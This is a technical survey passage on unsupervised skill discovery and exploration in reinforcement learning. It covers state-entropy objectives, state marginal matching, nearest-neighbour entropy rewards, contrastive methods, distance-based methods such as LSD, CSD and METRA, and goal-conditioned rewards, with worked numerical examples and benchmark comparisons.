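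## Rewarding coverage of the state space

Skills can be easy to tell apart and still leave most of an environment unvisited, so several methods reward coverage directly. They usually measure coverage by the state entropy H(S), which is largest when the agent divides its time among the states as evenly as the dynamics allow.

### Why entropy is not an ordinary reward

State entropy is the average of −log ρ^π(s), which resembles a reward for visiting rare states but changes with the policy, whereas an ordinary reward gives each state a fixed value. Suppose an agent chooses between a left and a right room at the start of each episode and stays there. If it goes left nine times in ten, −log₂ ρ^π(s) is 0.15 bits for the left room and 3.32 for the right. An algorithm that treats these values as fixed will send the agent right every time. The left room then becomes the rare one, and the next update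 sends the agent left every time. State entropy is highest when the agent chooses each room half the time, whereas a fixed reward always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices.

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) prove in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* that entropy is concave in the state distribution but not in the policy. Mixing two state distributions never gives an entropy below the average of their entropies, but averaging two policies' action probabilities can. For example, an agent goes left or right twice and ends at one of three points, depending on how often it went right. One policy first goes right with probability 1/3. After a right it always goes right again, and after a left it chooses evenly. A second policy does the same with left and right exchanged. Both policies reach each end point with probability 1/3. Averaging their action probabilities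 gives a policy that reaches the three points with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which has lower entropy.

Their algorithm therefore mixes whole policies:

1. Estimate the state distribution of the current mixture.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the slope of the entropy at that distribution. Up to a constant this is −log ρ(s).
3. Train a new policy on this reward, which now stays fixed.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the old weights by 1 − η.

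At the start of each episode the agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it to the end. In the two-room example, suppose the mixture starts with a policy that always goes left, and η is 0.1. After seven rounds the agent goes right 52 per cent of the time, and from then on the proportion stays close to half. A smaller η keeps the proportion closer to half but takes more rounds to get there.

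If steps 1 and 3 are accurate enough, the mixture comes within ε of the maximum entropy. The number of rounds that guarantees this grows roughly in proportion to the number of states divided by ε². For 100 states and ε = 0.1 nats, the formula gives about 25 million rounds, so the guarantee's value is theoretical. In small experiments on mountain car, a pendulum and the ant, the agents spread out after far fewer rounds. As the mixture grew, the ant reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time.

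### Matching a chosen distribution

Equal time in every state is not always desirable, since a robot can reach many states in which it has dropped the object it should handle. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, let the user choose a target distribution p*(s) and minimize D_KL(ρ^π‖p*). The reward is

log p*(s) − log ρ^π(s)

This reward is positive in states the agent visits less often than the target distribution specifies, and negative in states it visits more often. With a uniform target, minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the state entropy H(S).

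A learned density model estimates ρ^π. If the policy and the model each respond only to the other's latest version, they go back and forth like the agent in the two rooms. On a small grid, Lee and colleagues saw both alternate between the left and right halves. They prevent this with fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the other's past strategies. The agent then explores with a policy drawn at random from all training rounds.

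In one cell of the same grid, moves had especially random results. Several other exploration methods, including rewards for prediction error, favoured that cell, but state marginal matching visited all cells about equally. Randomness raises state entropy only if it leads to a wider spread of states.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies in simulation to turn a knob with a three-fingered hand. On the real hand, these policies turned the knob through a wider range of angles than soft actor-critic did. In a separate test on a simulated arm, the target distribution gave low probability to states in which a block had fallen off the table. When the arm later had to find goals, its success rate was 20 per cent above that of the next best method. The other exploration methods were given the same information about which states to prefer, so the target distribution alone does not explain the difference.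 Averaging over past policies seems to explain most of it, because without averaging the method did about as well as its best competitor.

### Entropy from distances

Estimating a density is hard when states are images. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, instead measure how far each state lies from others the agent has visited. Their method, Active Pre-Training (APT), converts each image to a vector x of d numbers and finds its k nearest neighbours x_1, …, x_k in a batch of past experience. The reward is

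r = log(1 + (1/k) Σ_j ‖x − x_j‖^d)

In one dimension, an average distance of 3 gives a reward of log 4, or 1.39 nats, and an average distance of 0.1 gives 0.10 nats. States in sparsely visited regions therefore get a higher reward. The average logarithm of the distance to the k-th neighbour is a standard estimate of entropy, up to scale and a constant. Liu and Abbeel average over all k neighbours because they found this more stable.

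The reward depends on the network that produces the vectors. APT trains it to give similar vectors to two randomly shifted and recoloured copies of the same image, and different vectors to different images. The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, *URLB* (2021), implements versions of APT whose network learns to predict the next vector from an action, or the action from two successive vectors. The choice of training method matters because stretching the vectors changes this reward but not the mutual information. Finding neighbours among all past states takes a lot of computation, so *AMPED* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares each state with only the 5,000 most recent ones.

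### What entropy alone leaves out

Rearranging the forward form of the mutual information gives

H(S) = I(S;Z) + H(S|Z)

An agent can increase the state entropy H(S) by making its skills differ from one another, which raises the mutual information, or by making each skill less predictable, which does not.

Suppose a device sends the agent to one of eight cells uniformly at random, whatever the agent does. The final cell has an entropy of 3 bits, the maximum for eight cells. But the distribution is the same for every skill, so H(S|Z) is also 3 bits and the mutual information is zero.

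| What determines the final cell | H(S) | H(S\|Z) | I(S;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device, among 8 cells | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| The skill, among 4 cells | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| The skill, among 8 cells | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

An agent that maximizes state entropy would choose the device over a hall where it can walk to any of four cells, whereas one that maximizes mutual information would choose the hall.

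The two objectives agree when each skill always leads to one state, because H(S|Z) is then zero and the mutual information equals the state entropy. This requires actions with predictable results, at least as many skills as final states, and an observer who sees only the final state. If the observer sees every state along the way, H(S|Z) is positive for any skill that moves the agent, even in a deterministic environment.

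Lee and colleagues use the same decomposition to train several policies at once. Under skill z, the reward becomes

log p*(s) − log ρ(s|z) + log p(z|s) − log p(z)

The last two terms are the reward in DIAYN, apart from its bonus for random actions. The term −log ρ(s|z) rewards each skill for visiting states that it rarely visits. Lee and colleagues suggest that earlier skill methods failed on complex tasks because they lacked this term. It encourages coverage, but it is also the term that rewards the random device.

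### Exploring before learning skills

Campos and colleagues avoid this trade-off during skill learning by settling the state distribution beforehand. Their method, Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), has three stages:

1. **Explore.** Collect states that cover the environment, for example with state marginal matching. A dataset of human play could also supply them.
2. **Discover.** Train an autoencoder on those states. Its encoder assigns a skill z to each state, and its decoder q(s|z) predicts which states belong to each skill.
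3. **Learn.** Train the skill-conditioned policy with the reward log q(s|z).

The reward leaves out the forward form's −log p(s) because p(s) no longer depends on the policy and is constant if the distribution is uniform. The reward function also stays fixed during training. The new policy can earn the full reward in a state it has never visited if the first stage found that state.

The decoder is Gaussian, so the reward falls with the square of the straight-line distance from the skill's predicted state. That state is in effect the agent's goal, and if a wall blocks the way, the agent can get stuck at the point of the wall nearest the goal. Campos and colleagues needed another technique to escape such traps in the large maze with narrow passages.

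In the 5-by-5 maze, EDL's skills spread over the whole area, including the right side that the other methods had missed. They did so even when the agent had to explore for itself. Moving the starting point in the corridor from the centre to the left end made little difference to the skills. In a tree-shaped maze, sampling states only from the right-hand side produced skills that stayed on that side. State marginal matching could not explore the large maze, so Campos and colleagues supplied states sampled directly from it. EDL's good coverage of that maze is therefore evidence only for its second and third stages.

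The autoencoder receives states but no information about how the agent reached them. In the example of the random device, it could assign one skill to each of the eight cells, and the third stage would then try to train eight skills that no policy can carry out.

### Learning coverage and skills together

Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) learns both at once. It starts from H(τ) − H(τ|z), where τ is a pair of successive states. Laskin (2022) argues in *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* that earlier discriminators fail in complex environments because they need exponentially many varied examples to be accurate.

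CIC replaces the discriminator with two networks, one for transitions and one for skills. For each skill, the networks learn to match the transition that came from it against N − 1 others in a batch. If c(τ,z) is the cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs and T is a constant, the score is

c(τ,z)/T − log[(1/N) Σ_j exp(c(τ_j,z)/T)]

The score is high when a skill's own transition resembles the skill more than the other transitions do. This score is used only to train the networks. In the version Laskin describes, the agent's reward is instead the nearest-neighbour entropy of the transition vectors, much as in APT.

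CIC therefore doesn't directly reward an agent for behaving differently when z changes. Cho and colleagues found that CIC's skills covered almost all of a tree-shaped maze but were hard to tell apart, and they suspect the lack of a direct reward made them so. Laskin takes CIC's strong benchmark results as a sign that the mutual-information objective was sound and only needed a better approximation, but the entropy reward could equally explain those results.

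*APS* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021), by contrast, keeps a skill term in the reward by combining APT with an earlier method, VISR. In VISR, a skill is a vector w of length 1, and a network turns each state into features φ(s), also of length 1. The skill reward is the dot product φ(s)·w, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. APS uses this reward for −H(S|Z) and APT's nearest-neighbour reward for H(S).

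The method also learns successor features, which predict the discounted sum of future φ(s) under each skill. If a later task's reward is approximately φ(s)·w for some w, the agent can find that w by linear regression and then run the matching skill.

Liu and Abbeel show why both terms are needed using a grid in which the agent must pick up a key to open a passage. With one key and one passage, VISR succeeded more often than APT, possibly because its successor features adapt quickly to a new reward. With two keys and two passages, APT did much better because the agent had to explore further. Liu and Abbeel's nearest-neighbour term matches the entropy only up to a scale factor and a constant, so adding it to the skill term does not give a true lower bound on mutual information.

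### Balancing the two aims

AMPED, a 2025 method, is based on the observation that coverage and skill diversity often require opposite changes to the policy. Cho and colleagues found that the gradients of the two objectives conflicted, meaning their dot product was negative, for more than 99.9 per cent of samples on a simulated walker and a quadruped, and for about 78 per cent on a robot arm.

The exploration reward in AMPED combines nearest-neighbour entropy with random network distillation. The contrastive diversity reward is high when states from the same skill are close together and states from different skills are far apart. When the gradients of the two rewards conflict, AMPED removes from one of them the part that opposes the other. Suppose the exploration gradient is (1, 0) and the diversity gradient is (−1, 1). Changing the exploration gradient gives (0.5, 0.5), which is at right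 angles to the diversity gradient. The summed update, (−0.5, 1.5), keeps the full improvement in diversity but still makes exploration worse. AMPED therefore chooses at random which gradient to change, with a probability set separately for each environment.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on 12 URLB tasks, with 2 million steps of pretraining and 100,000 steps of training on each task. The method's interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, was 9.7 per cent above APT's and 15.0 per cent above CIC's. They then removed its components one at a time. The table gives each robot's total return over its four tasks.

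| Version | Walker | Quadruped | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AMPED | 3,021 | 3,010 | 581 |
| No random network distillation | 2,383 | 2,523 | 586 |
| No contrastive diversity reward | 2,849 | 2,938 | 485 |
| No gradient projection | 2,890 | 2,731 | 427 |

On the walker and quadruped, random network distillation contributed far more than the diversity reward. On the arm, the diversity reward and gradient projection mattered more. Scores on individual tasks varied considerably between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

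Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, change the skill term itself. Their method, SD3, uses the reward

log [ λρ(s|z) / (λp(z)ρ(s|z) + Σ_{z′≠z} p(z′)ρ(s|z′)) ]

With λ = 1, the average reward is the ordinary mutual information. A larger λ reduces the penalty for sharing states. If two equally likely skills visit a state equally often, the reward there is zero for λ = 1 but log(4/3), or 0.29 nats, for λ = 2. In a state that only one of them visits, the reward is log 2, or 0.69 nats, for both values of λ. Skills that each stay in their own tiny region are therefore still optimal, so SD3 needs a separate exploration bonus.

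An autoencoder estimates ρ(s|z) for every skill and supplies the bonus. In a finite environment, the bonus is roughly inversely proportional to the number of times skill z has visited state s. Unlike DISDAIN's bonus, it does not shrink for a skill when other skills visit the same state. In a maze, a bonus weight of 0.02 left areas unexplored, 0.08 made the skills erratic, and 0.04 gave both coverage and recognizable skills.

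SD3's interquartile mean on the same 12 tasks was 77.4 per cent of expert performance, compared with 75.2 for CIC, 67.7 for APT and 43.6 for APS. APS's low score shows that adding a skill term to an entropy reward does not guarantee an improvement. Xiao and colleagues also added random noise during pretraining, which can inflate an entropy estimate without giving the agent more control. With this noise, SD3 kept 86 per cent of its normal score and CIC kept 72 per cent, averaged over eight walker and quadruped tasks.

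Among the older methods, APT scored higher than CIC in Cho and colleagues' experiments but lower in Xiao and colleagues', although both studies used the same tasks, the same amount of training and ten random seeds. SD3's lead of about two points over CIC is smaller than this discrepancy. Neither study compared AMPED with SD3.

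## Making distance count

An entropy bonus leads an agent to visit more states, but mutual information is still as high for skills that end a centimetre apart as for skills that end on opposite sides of a field. Another group of methods replaces mutual information with a quantity that grows with the distance between states. These methods share one reward formula but measure distance differently.

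### The Wasserstein dependency measure

Mutual information is the KL divergence between two distributions over pairs of state and skill. In the first, p(s,z), each state comes with the skill that produced it. In the second, p(s)p(z), the pairing is random. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, kept the two distributions but replaced the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance:

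I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z))

The Wasserstein distance W(P,Q) is the least work needed to turn P into Q, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Formally, it is the minimum of E[d(x,y)] over all joint distributions of x and y in which x has distribution P and y has distribution Q.

Suppose two equally likely skills end in cells 10 and 11 of the 100-cell corridor. The true pairs are (skill 1, cell 10) and (skill 2, cell 11), each with probability ½. Random pairing gives all four combinations a probability of ¼. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving half the probability by one cell, so probability times distance is 0.5. If the skills end in cells 10 and 100, half the probability has to move 90 cells, and the product is 45. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

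This calculation assumes that changing the skill in a pair counts as a greater distance than moving the state. If changing the skill counted as a distance of only ten cells, the measure could never exceed 5.

Ozair and colleagues studied how to learn representations of images. A network trained to maximize mutual information often captures only a few of the objects in a scene, because small differences between images are enough to make the KL divergence large. They also prove that no high-confidence lower bound estimated from n samples can exceed log n, so a bound estimated from 1,000 samples can be at most 6.9 nats. This limit matters less for small sets of skills, since the mutual information for 50 skills is at most 3.9 nats.

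Computing the minimum directly is impractical, but the Wasserstein distance has an equivalent dual form:

I_W(S;Z) = max over f of E[f(s,z)] under p(s,z) − E[f(s,z)] under p(s)p(z)

Here f is a score that should be high for true pairs and low for random ones. It must be 1-Lipschitz, so the scores of two pairs can differ by at most the distance between those pairs. Without this constraint, doubling f would double the result, and the maximum would be infinite. In the corridor, let the score be 55 − s for skill 1 and s − 55 for skill 2, where s is the cell number. If skill 1 ends in cell 10 and skill 2 in cell 100, true pairs score 45 and random pairs average zero, so the difference is 45, as before. If they end in cells 10 and 11, the difference is at most 0.5 for any 1-Lipschitz score.

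### From the dual form to a reward

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, turn the dual form into a reward for skill learning in four steps:

1. Write the score as a dot product, f(s,z) = φ(s)ᵀψ(z), where φ and ψ are networks that output vectors. With enough dimensions, such products can represent any score. Each network gets its own Lipschitz constraint, which is easier to apply than a joint one but not equivalent to it.
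2. Let the observer see only the final state, s_T.
3. Write φ(s_T) as φ(s_0) plus the sum of the changes φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t). The start state is independent of the skill, so the φ(s_0) terms cancel.
4. Replace ψ(z) with z itself and choose a skill prior with mean zero, which removes the random-pairing term.

The result is a reward for each step from s to s′:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

The dot product measures how far the agent moves in the direction z. If z is (1, 0), the reward is 0.8 for a step that changes φ by (0.8, 0.6) and −1 for a step that changes it by (−1, 0). Over an episode, the rewards add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz, so the agent gets the most reward by moving as far as it can in the skill's direction. A discriminator's reward, by contrast, stops growing once the skill is recognizable.

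The agent gets no reward on average for randomness it cannot control. In the example of the device that sends the agent to one of eight cells, the final cell is independent of z and z has mean zero, so the expected reward is zero.

However, two skills that visit different rooms and return to the same bench also earn zero, because each skill's changes in φ cancel out. Step 4 also restricts the objective to behaviour that moves in a straight line through φ-space. Park and colleagues note that such behaviour need not be straight in the original state space, but they expect the restriction to cause some loss of variety.

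Another reason the prior needs a mean of zero is that skills that do the same thing could otherwise earn a positive average reward. Suppose two skills have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both take the agent to the same distant place, where φ has changed by (10, 0). Their rewards are 10 and 0, an average of 5. With the zero-mean codes (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the rewards are 10 and −10, an average of 0.

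### Straight-line distance

LSD, which Park and colleagues published in 2022, reached the same reward from a different starting point. They took VIC's lower bound with a Gaussian discriminator whose estimate of the skill is the change in φ over the run. If Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s_0), then

−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δᵀz − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖²

The last term does not depend on behaviour. The middle term penalizes large changes in φ. With z = 1 in one dimension, the first two terms together are highest at Δ = 1 and fall back to zero at Δ = 2. LSD keeps only Δᵀz and adds a constraint:

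‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The constraint stops φ from magnifying a tiny knee movement a hundredfold, because a bend of 0.01 radians can change φ by at most 0.01. LSD enforces this limit with spectral normalization, which rescales each layer of the network so that the layer cannot stretch distances.

LSD learned skills that moved the ant far in almost every direction. Averaged over eight runs, they covered more of the plane than those of any other method in the comparison, including versions of DIAYN and DADS restricted to x–y position. With 16 discrete skills, the ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

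Straight-line distance depends on the units of each variable. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres makes the same movement count a hundred times as much. Park and colleagues reduced this effect by normalizing the state variables, but normalization does not account for how hard each variable is to change. In FetchPush, moving the gripper already covers a large distance. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* found that LSD moved only the arm when it received the full state. LSD's earlier success with objects came from experiments that counted only the object's state.

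### Distance as difficulty

CSD, the method in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, treats a transition as long if it is unlikely under the agent's current skills. A network predicts the next state as a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), and the distance is

d(s,s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

Suppose the model predicts no movement on average, with a variance of 4 cm² for the gripper and 0.01 cm² for the object. Each movement is squared and divided by its variance, so moving the gripper by 1 cm counts as 0.25 and moving the object by 1 cm counts as 100. Once the agent regularly pushes the object, the object's variance might rise to 1 cm², and the same push would count as 1. The agent then has more to gain from something it cannot yet do. Changing the units no longer matters, because the squared movement and the variance change by the same factor.

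This d is not a true distance, because it can differ between the two directions and violate the triangle inequality. The paper proves that the constraint still works, because it has the same effect as one based on a valid distance that is never larger than d. For example, if d is 10 from A to C but only 2 from A to B and 3 from B to C, the limits on A to B and B to C keep φ(A) and φ(C) within 5 of each other.

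In three environments with a simulated arm, only CSD learned to move the object without being told that the object mattered. With 16 discrete skills each in a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, CSD accomplished an average of 10 tasks, DIAYN 4, LSD 2 and DADS none. As expected, the measured distance for sliding a cabinet door was large at about 4,000 episodes and fell once the agent had mastered the door. The agent then went on to lift a kettle and open a microwave. Normalizing LSD's state variables did not produce comparable results in the arm environments, so CSD's advantage seems to come from its learned distance.

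### Distance in steps

Neither method had been shown to work from camera images. CSD's experiments used only state variables, and the straight-line distance between two images is a poor measure of how far apart the scenes are. METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps an agent needs to get from one state to another. This number depends on the environment's dynamics and is the same whether the agent sees coordinates or pixels. Two points on opposite sides of a wall might be one metre apart in a straight line but 40 steps apart in temporal distance.

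METRA does not have to calculate these distances. It requires only that

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair of adjacent states

If each step changes φ by at most 1, then 40 steps change it by at most 40. The constraint on single steps therefore guarantees that distances in φ never exceed temporal distances.

Training repeats four operations:

1. Draw a skill z, run the policy, and store the transitions.
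2. Update φ to increase the average of (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz + λ min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²).
3. Raise λ if steps exceed the limit, and lower it if they stay within it.
4. Train the policy with soft actor-critic on the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz.

The number λ sets the penalty for breaking the constraint, and ε is a small tolerance.

When φ has only a few dimensions, it cannot represent everything about the state, so the objective favours the variables along which the agent can travel for the most time steps. An ant can move a leg in a few time steps, but crossing the floor takes hundreds, so a two-dimensional φ should come to represent location. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which summarizes data by the directions in which they vary most. DADS needed a person to select the x–y coordinates, whereas METRA can find them from the dynamics.

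Park and colleagues ran experiments on an ant and a half cheetah with state variables, and on a quadruped, a humanoid and a kitchen with 64-by-64-pixel colour images. Coloured floors let the agents infer their location from the images. With eight seeds per method, METRA had the best coverage in most environments. Of the 12 methods compared, only METRA learned varied locomotion for the quadruped and humanoid from images. LSD did well with state variables but failed with images. Methods that only explore did not fully cover the ant's or the humanoid's surroundings, even counting every place they visited during training. A higher-level policy that chose among METRA's skills was best or nearly best on all five later tasks.

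For the walking robots, coverage was measured by the area or distance travelled, which temporal distance tends to favour. The results show that METRA learns to travel far without being explicitly trained to do so, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of behaviour. With discrete skills, METRA also learned a backflip and static poses.

| Method | What limits the change in φ | What the distance overlooks |
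|---|---|---|
| LSD | Straight-line distance | How hard a change is to bring about |
| CSD | Improbability of the transition under current skills | Possibly slow movements |
| METRA | Number of steps | The harder direction of one-way changes |

The last entry arises because the distance between φ(x) and φ(y) is the same in both directions, while temporal distance can differ by direction. If descending a hill takes 5 steps and climbing it takes 50, the top and bottom can be at most 5 apart in φ. Breaking a vase in one step changes φ by at most 1, even though no number of steps will restore the vase. Park and colleagues say their environments were mostly symmetric and suggest using a distance that depends on direction in environments that are not.

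### A mutual-information account of METRA

*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of METRA's benefits can be explained within the mutual-information framework, although METRA's success had seemed to show that skill learning had to abandon it. The argument concerns the constraint, the training of φ and the policy's reward.

METRA's theory needs the limit on representation change to hold for every pair of adjacent states, but its algorithm has only one multiplier, λ, for all pairs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the algorithm limits the average squared change instead, and prove that this average should equal 1 at the optimum. After training METRA on the ant for 20 million steps, they sampled 10,000 transitions and found an average of 0.9884. They infer from the variation in individual values that the limit does not hold for every pair.

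A limit on the average squared change is weaker than a limit on every step. If half the steps had a squared change of 0.25 and the other half 1.75, the average would be 1, but ten of the larger steps in a row could cover 13.2 units of φ instead of at most 10. Distances in φ would then not be reliable lower bounds on the number of steps.

METRA's algorithm restricts this trade-off, because a pair below the limit contributes at most ε to the balance. With ε at 0.001, it takes about 500 such pairs to offset one that exceeds the limit by 0.5. Zheng and colleagues leave ε out of their analysis because it is small, but a smaller ε makes the cap stricter. Their measurement is therefore better evidence that the constraint is loose in practice than their derivation is.

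**The training of φ.** For any φ, the following is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions:

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[vᵀz] − E[log E_z′ exp(vᵀz′)], where v = φ(s′) − φ(s)

The first term rewards φ for matching each transition with its own skill. The second penalizes φ for matching the transition with randomly drawn skills z′. Losses that compare true pairs with random ones are called contrastive.

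METRA's objective for φ has the same first term. If skills are vectors of length 1 with d dimensions, uniformly distributed over all directions, a Taylor expansion to second order gives

log E_z′ exp(vᵀz′) ≈ ‖v‖²/(2d)

METRA's penalty, λ‖v‖², therefore has the same form, and the two match when λ is 1/(2d). The approximation is accurate only for small changes. With two dimensions and a change of length 1, the exact value is 0.236 and the approximation is 0.25, but for length 3 they are 1.59 and 2.25. On the trained ant, Zheng and colleagues measured a slope of 0.2309, close to the predicted 0.25.

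They also tested the claim directly by training METRA's φ with the contrastive bound instead of the Wasserstein objective. The ant's coverage was just as good, so the Wasserstein objective was not necessary for training φ, at least in this environment.

Earlier mutual-information methods train the discriminator and the policy on the same bound. METRA trains φ with both terms but rewards the policy with vᵀz alone. The omitted term, −log E_z′ exp(vᵀz′), is never positive, and it becomes more negative as changes in φ grow. Zheng and colleagues call it an "anti-exploration" term.

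With two-dimensional skills, a change of length 1 in the skill's direction gets a reward of 1 without this term and 0.76 with it. A change of length 10 gets 10 without it but only 2.06 with it. LSD had made nearly the same modification when it dropped ½‖Δ‖² from VIC's bound.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the remaining reward as an approximate lower bound on I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;v), an example of an information bottleneck. The second part favours changes in φ that vary little. An agent can still explore widely under this objective, because repeating nearly the same step takes it far. The experiments that remove the term from the reward or restore it are more informative than the derivation, which relies on several approximations.

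### Contrastive successor features

The analysis led Zheng and colleagues to a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). CSF trains φ on the contrastive bound, so it doesn't need λ or its updates. Like METRA, it rewards the policy with (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz. Its critic predicts successor features, here the discounted sum of future changes in φ, and their dot product with z gives the expected return.

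They compared CSF with METRA and other methods on METRA's five environments and on Robobin, in which a simulated arm handles objects. They ran each method with ten seeds. The table lists the environments in which CSF or METRA had an advantage over the other.

| Test | CSF ahead | METRA ahead |
|---|---|---|
| States or tasks covered | Robobin | Quadruped |
| Time spent at a given goal | Ant | Quadruped, humanoid, kitchen |
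| Higher-level policy on a later task | Ant with several goals | Quadruped; slightly, half cheetah and humanoid |

Overall, CSF and METRA performed about equally well. Both were sensitive to the number of skill dimensions, though METRA was less so, and for some robots the two methods were given different numbers. For the humanoid, CSF had eight dimensions and METRA had two. Neither method performed consistently in MiniHack, a game environment where the agent had to find its way through five rooms whose layout changed.

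Several ablations on the ant show which parts of CSF matter:

- **Plain mutual information as the reward.** When Zheng and colleagues put the missing term back into the policy's reward, CSF failed to discover skills.
- **Other ways of scoring transitions.** They replaced (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz with a network that takes both states at once, and with two scores based on distances. All three alternatives performed very badly.
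- **The weight on random pairs.** CSF multiplies the second term of the contrastive bound by ξ = 5. Weights of 2, 5 and 10 gave good coverage, but weights of 1 or less reduced it.

A plausible explanation for the second result is that changes in φ cancel when the agent turns back, so it can accumulate reward only by making progress. If a network instead scores each pair of states separately, the agent might earn reward by moving back and forth.

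The third result complicates the mutual-information account. With ξ = 1, φ is trained on the contrastive bound itself. Larger values of ξ worked better, even though they give a looser lower bound.

Zheng and colleagues make a strong case that a mutual-information bound can replace METRA's constraint in training φ. Their results also support METRA's objection to mutual information as a goal for the policy, since CSF failed when they restored the full bound as a reward. The successful version rewards the policy for distance in φ. CSF also keeps a rough form of temporal distance, because its second term discourages large changes in a single step, and the agent has to take many steps in one direction to go far. CSF counts as mutual-information skill learning if the term requires a mutual-information objective only for φ, but not if it requires the same objective for the policy.

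The failed reward was only one lower bound. Levy and colleagues' argument about loose bounds also suggests that a tighter one might still produce varied skills, which the ablation does not test.

### When the features recover the true state

If φ determines which movements count as distance, it matters what φ represents. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under certain conditions CSF recovers the true state variables up to a linear transformation:

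φ(o) = As

Here s is the true state, o is what the agent observes, such as an image, and A is a fixed matrix. If the true state is a position (x, y), φ might be (2x + y, x − y). Adding the two features gives 3x, and subtracting the second from x gives y. A feature such as x³ would not qualify, because no linear formula can recover x from it.

The theorem requires the following:

- Different states produce different observations.
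- The skills span all the dimensions of the state.
- Every change of state, s′ − s, has length 1. Under skill z these changes cluster around the direction z, and over all skills they are uniform in direction.
- An ideal observer could identify the skill from a pair of successive states.
- The discriminator uses the dot product (φ(o′) − φ(o))ᵀz, and training reaches the global optimum.

The third condition is hard to meet. A walking robot's legs swing back and forth whichever way it goes, so its full state does not change steadily in one direction. Reizinger and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues' measurements on the ant as support, but those are of changes in the learned φ, and the theorem requires the condition to hold for the true state.

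They tested the conclusion by fitting a linear formula from φ to the simulator's state variables. The fit was good for the half cheetah, ant and quadruped when the agent observed the state directly. In these cases φ could have copied its input, though nothing in the objective obviously required it to. For a quadruped observed through images, the fit was good for φ but only moderate for changes in φ. With too few fixed skills, the fit and the coverage got worse, as the theory predicts.

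The theorem also requires φ to have at least as many dimensions as the state. The ant has 29 state variables, but METRA and the version of CSF from Zheng and colleagues both used a two-dimensional φ for it. Using fewer dimensions made the linear fit worse, but CSF's skills still performed well when Reizinger and colleagues tested them on tasks. Skills can therefore be useful even when φ doesn't recover the whole state.

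Their analysis also explains why too much randomness in the policy is harmful. A maximum-entropy policy chooses all actions with equal probability in every state, so its actions and the resulting changes in φ are independent of the skill z. Since z has mean zero, the expected reward is zero. An observer could not identify the skill either, so the fourth condition of the theorem fails.

The proof covers only a completely random policy, so it does not rule out a small entropy bonus. METRA trains with soft actor-critic, which includes one. In DIAYN's experiments, only a large bonus made the skills hard to tell apart.

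## Goals in place of skills

A user who wants a skill-based agent to reach a particular state must first find the skill that leads there. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning avoids this search by giving the policy the target state. The training procedure draws a goal g before each episode and rewards the policy π(a|s,g) for reaching it. Although the approach dates back at least to 1993, long before skill discovery, its usual distance reward is a variational bound on the mutual information between the goal and the states the agent visits.

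### Squared distance as a fixed discriminator

Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the discriminator bound and put a goal g in place of the skill:

I(S;G) ≥ E[log q(g|s) − log p(g)]

They don't train q. They set it to a Gaussian centred on the state s that the agent has reached, with the same variance σ² in each of the d dimensions. Its logarithm is

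log q(g|s) = −‖g − s‖²/(2σ²) − (d/2) log(2πσ²)

The last term is constant and log p(g) does not depend on the policy, which leaves only the squared distance to the goal. The policy that maximizes this bound therefore minimizes the average squared distance.

*Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2023) shows that another fixed discriminator yields the other common reward, which is 0 within a set distance of the goal and −1 outside it. This discriminator is a density with one value near the reached state and a lower value everywhere else.

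With a fixed discriminator, the reward function never changes during training, but the bound on mutual information can be loose. Suppose goals are spread evenly along a ten-metre line, and the agent stops with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.1 metres. Ignoring the ends of the line, the goal and the final position share about 3.19 nats of information. The bound is 1.38 nats when the discriminator's σ is 1 metre, and 3.19 nats when σ is 0.1 metres.

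### What learning the variance or the representation adds

Choi and colleagues therefore learn σ separately for each dimension. For a given policy, the bound is highest when σ² equals the average squared error in that dimension. An error of a given size then lowers the bound most in the dimensions that the agent controls best.

They tested this on a point that moves in two dimensions, with a random wind along one of them. The learned σ was 0.368 in the calm dimension and 1.648 in the windy one, which makes the penalty for the same miss about 20 times as large in the calm dimension. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent learned to reach goals in the calm dimension faster with a learned variance than with a fixed one.

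The average error also depends on how much the agent has learned so far. A dimension that is controllable but difficult would start with a large variance and so a weak reward, which could slow learning in that dimension. The wind experiment does not cover this case.

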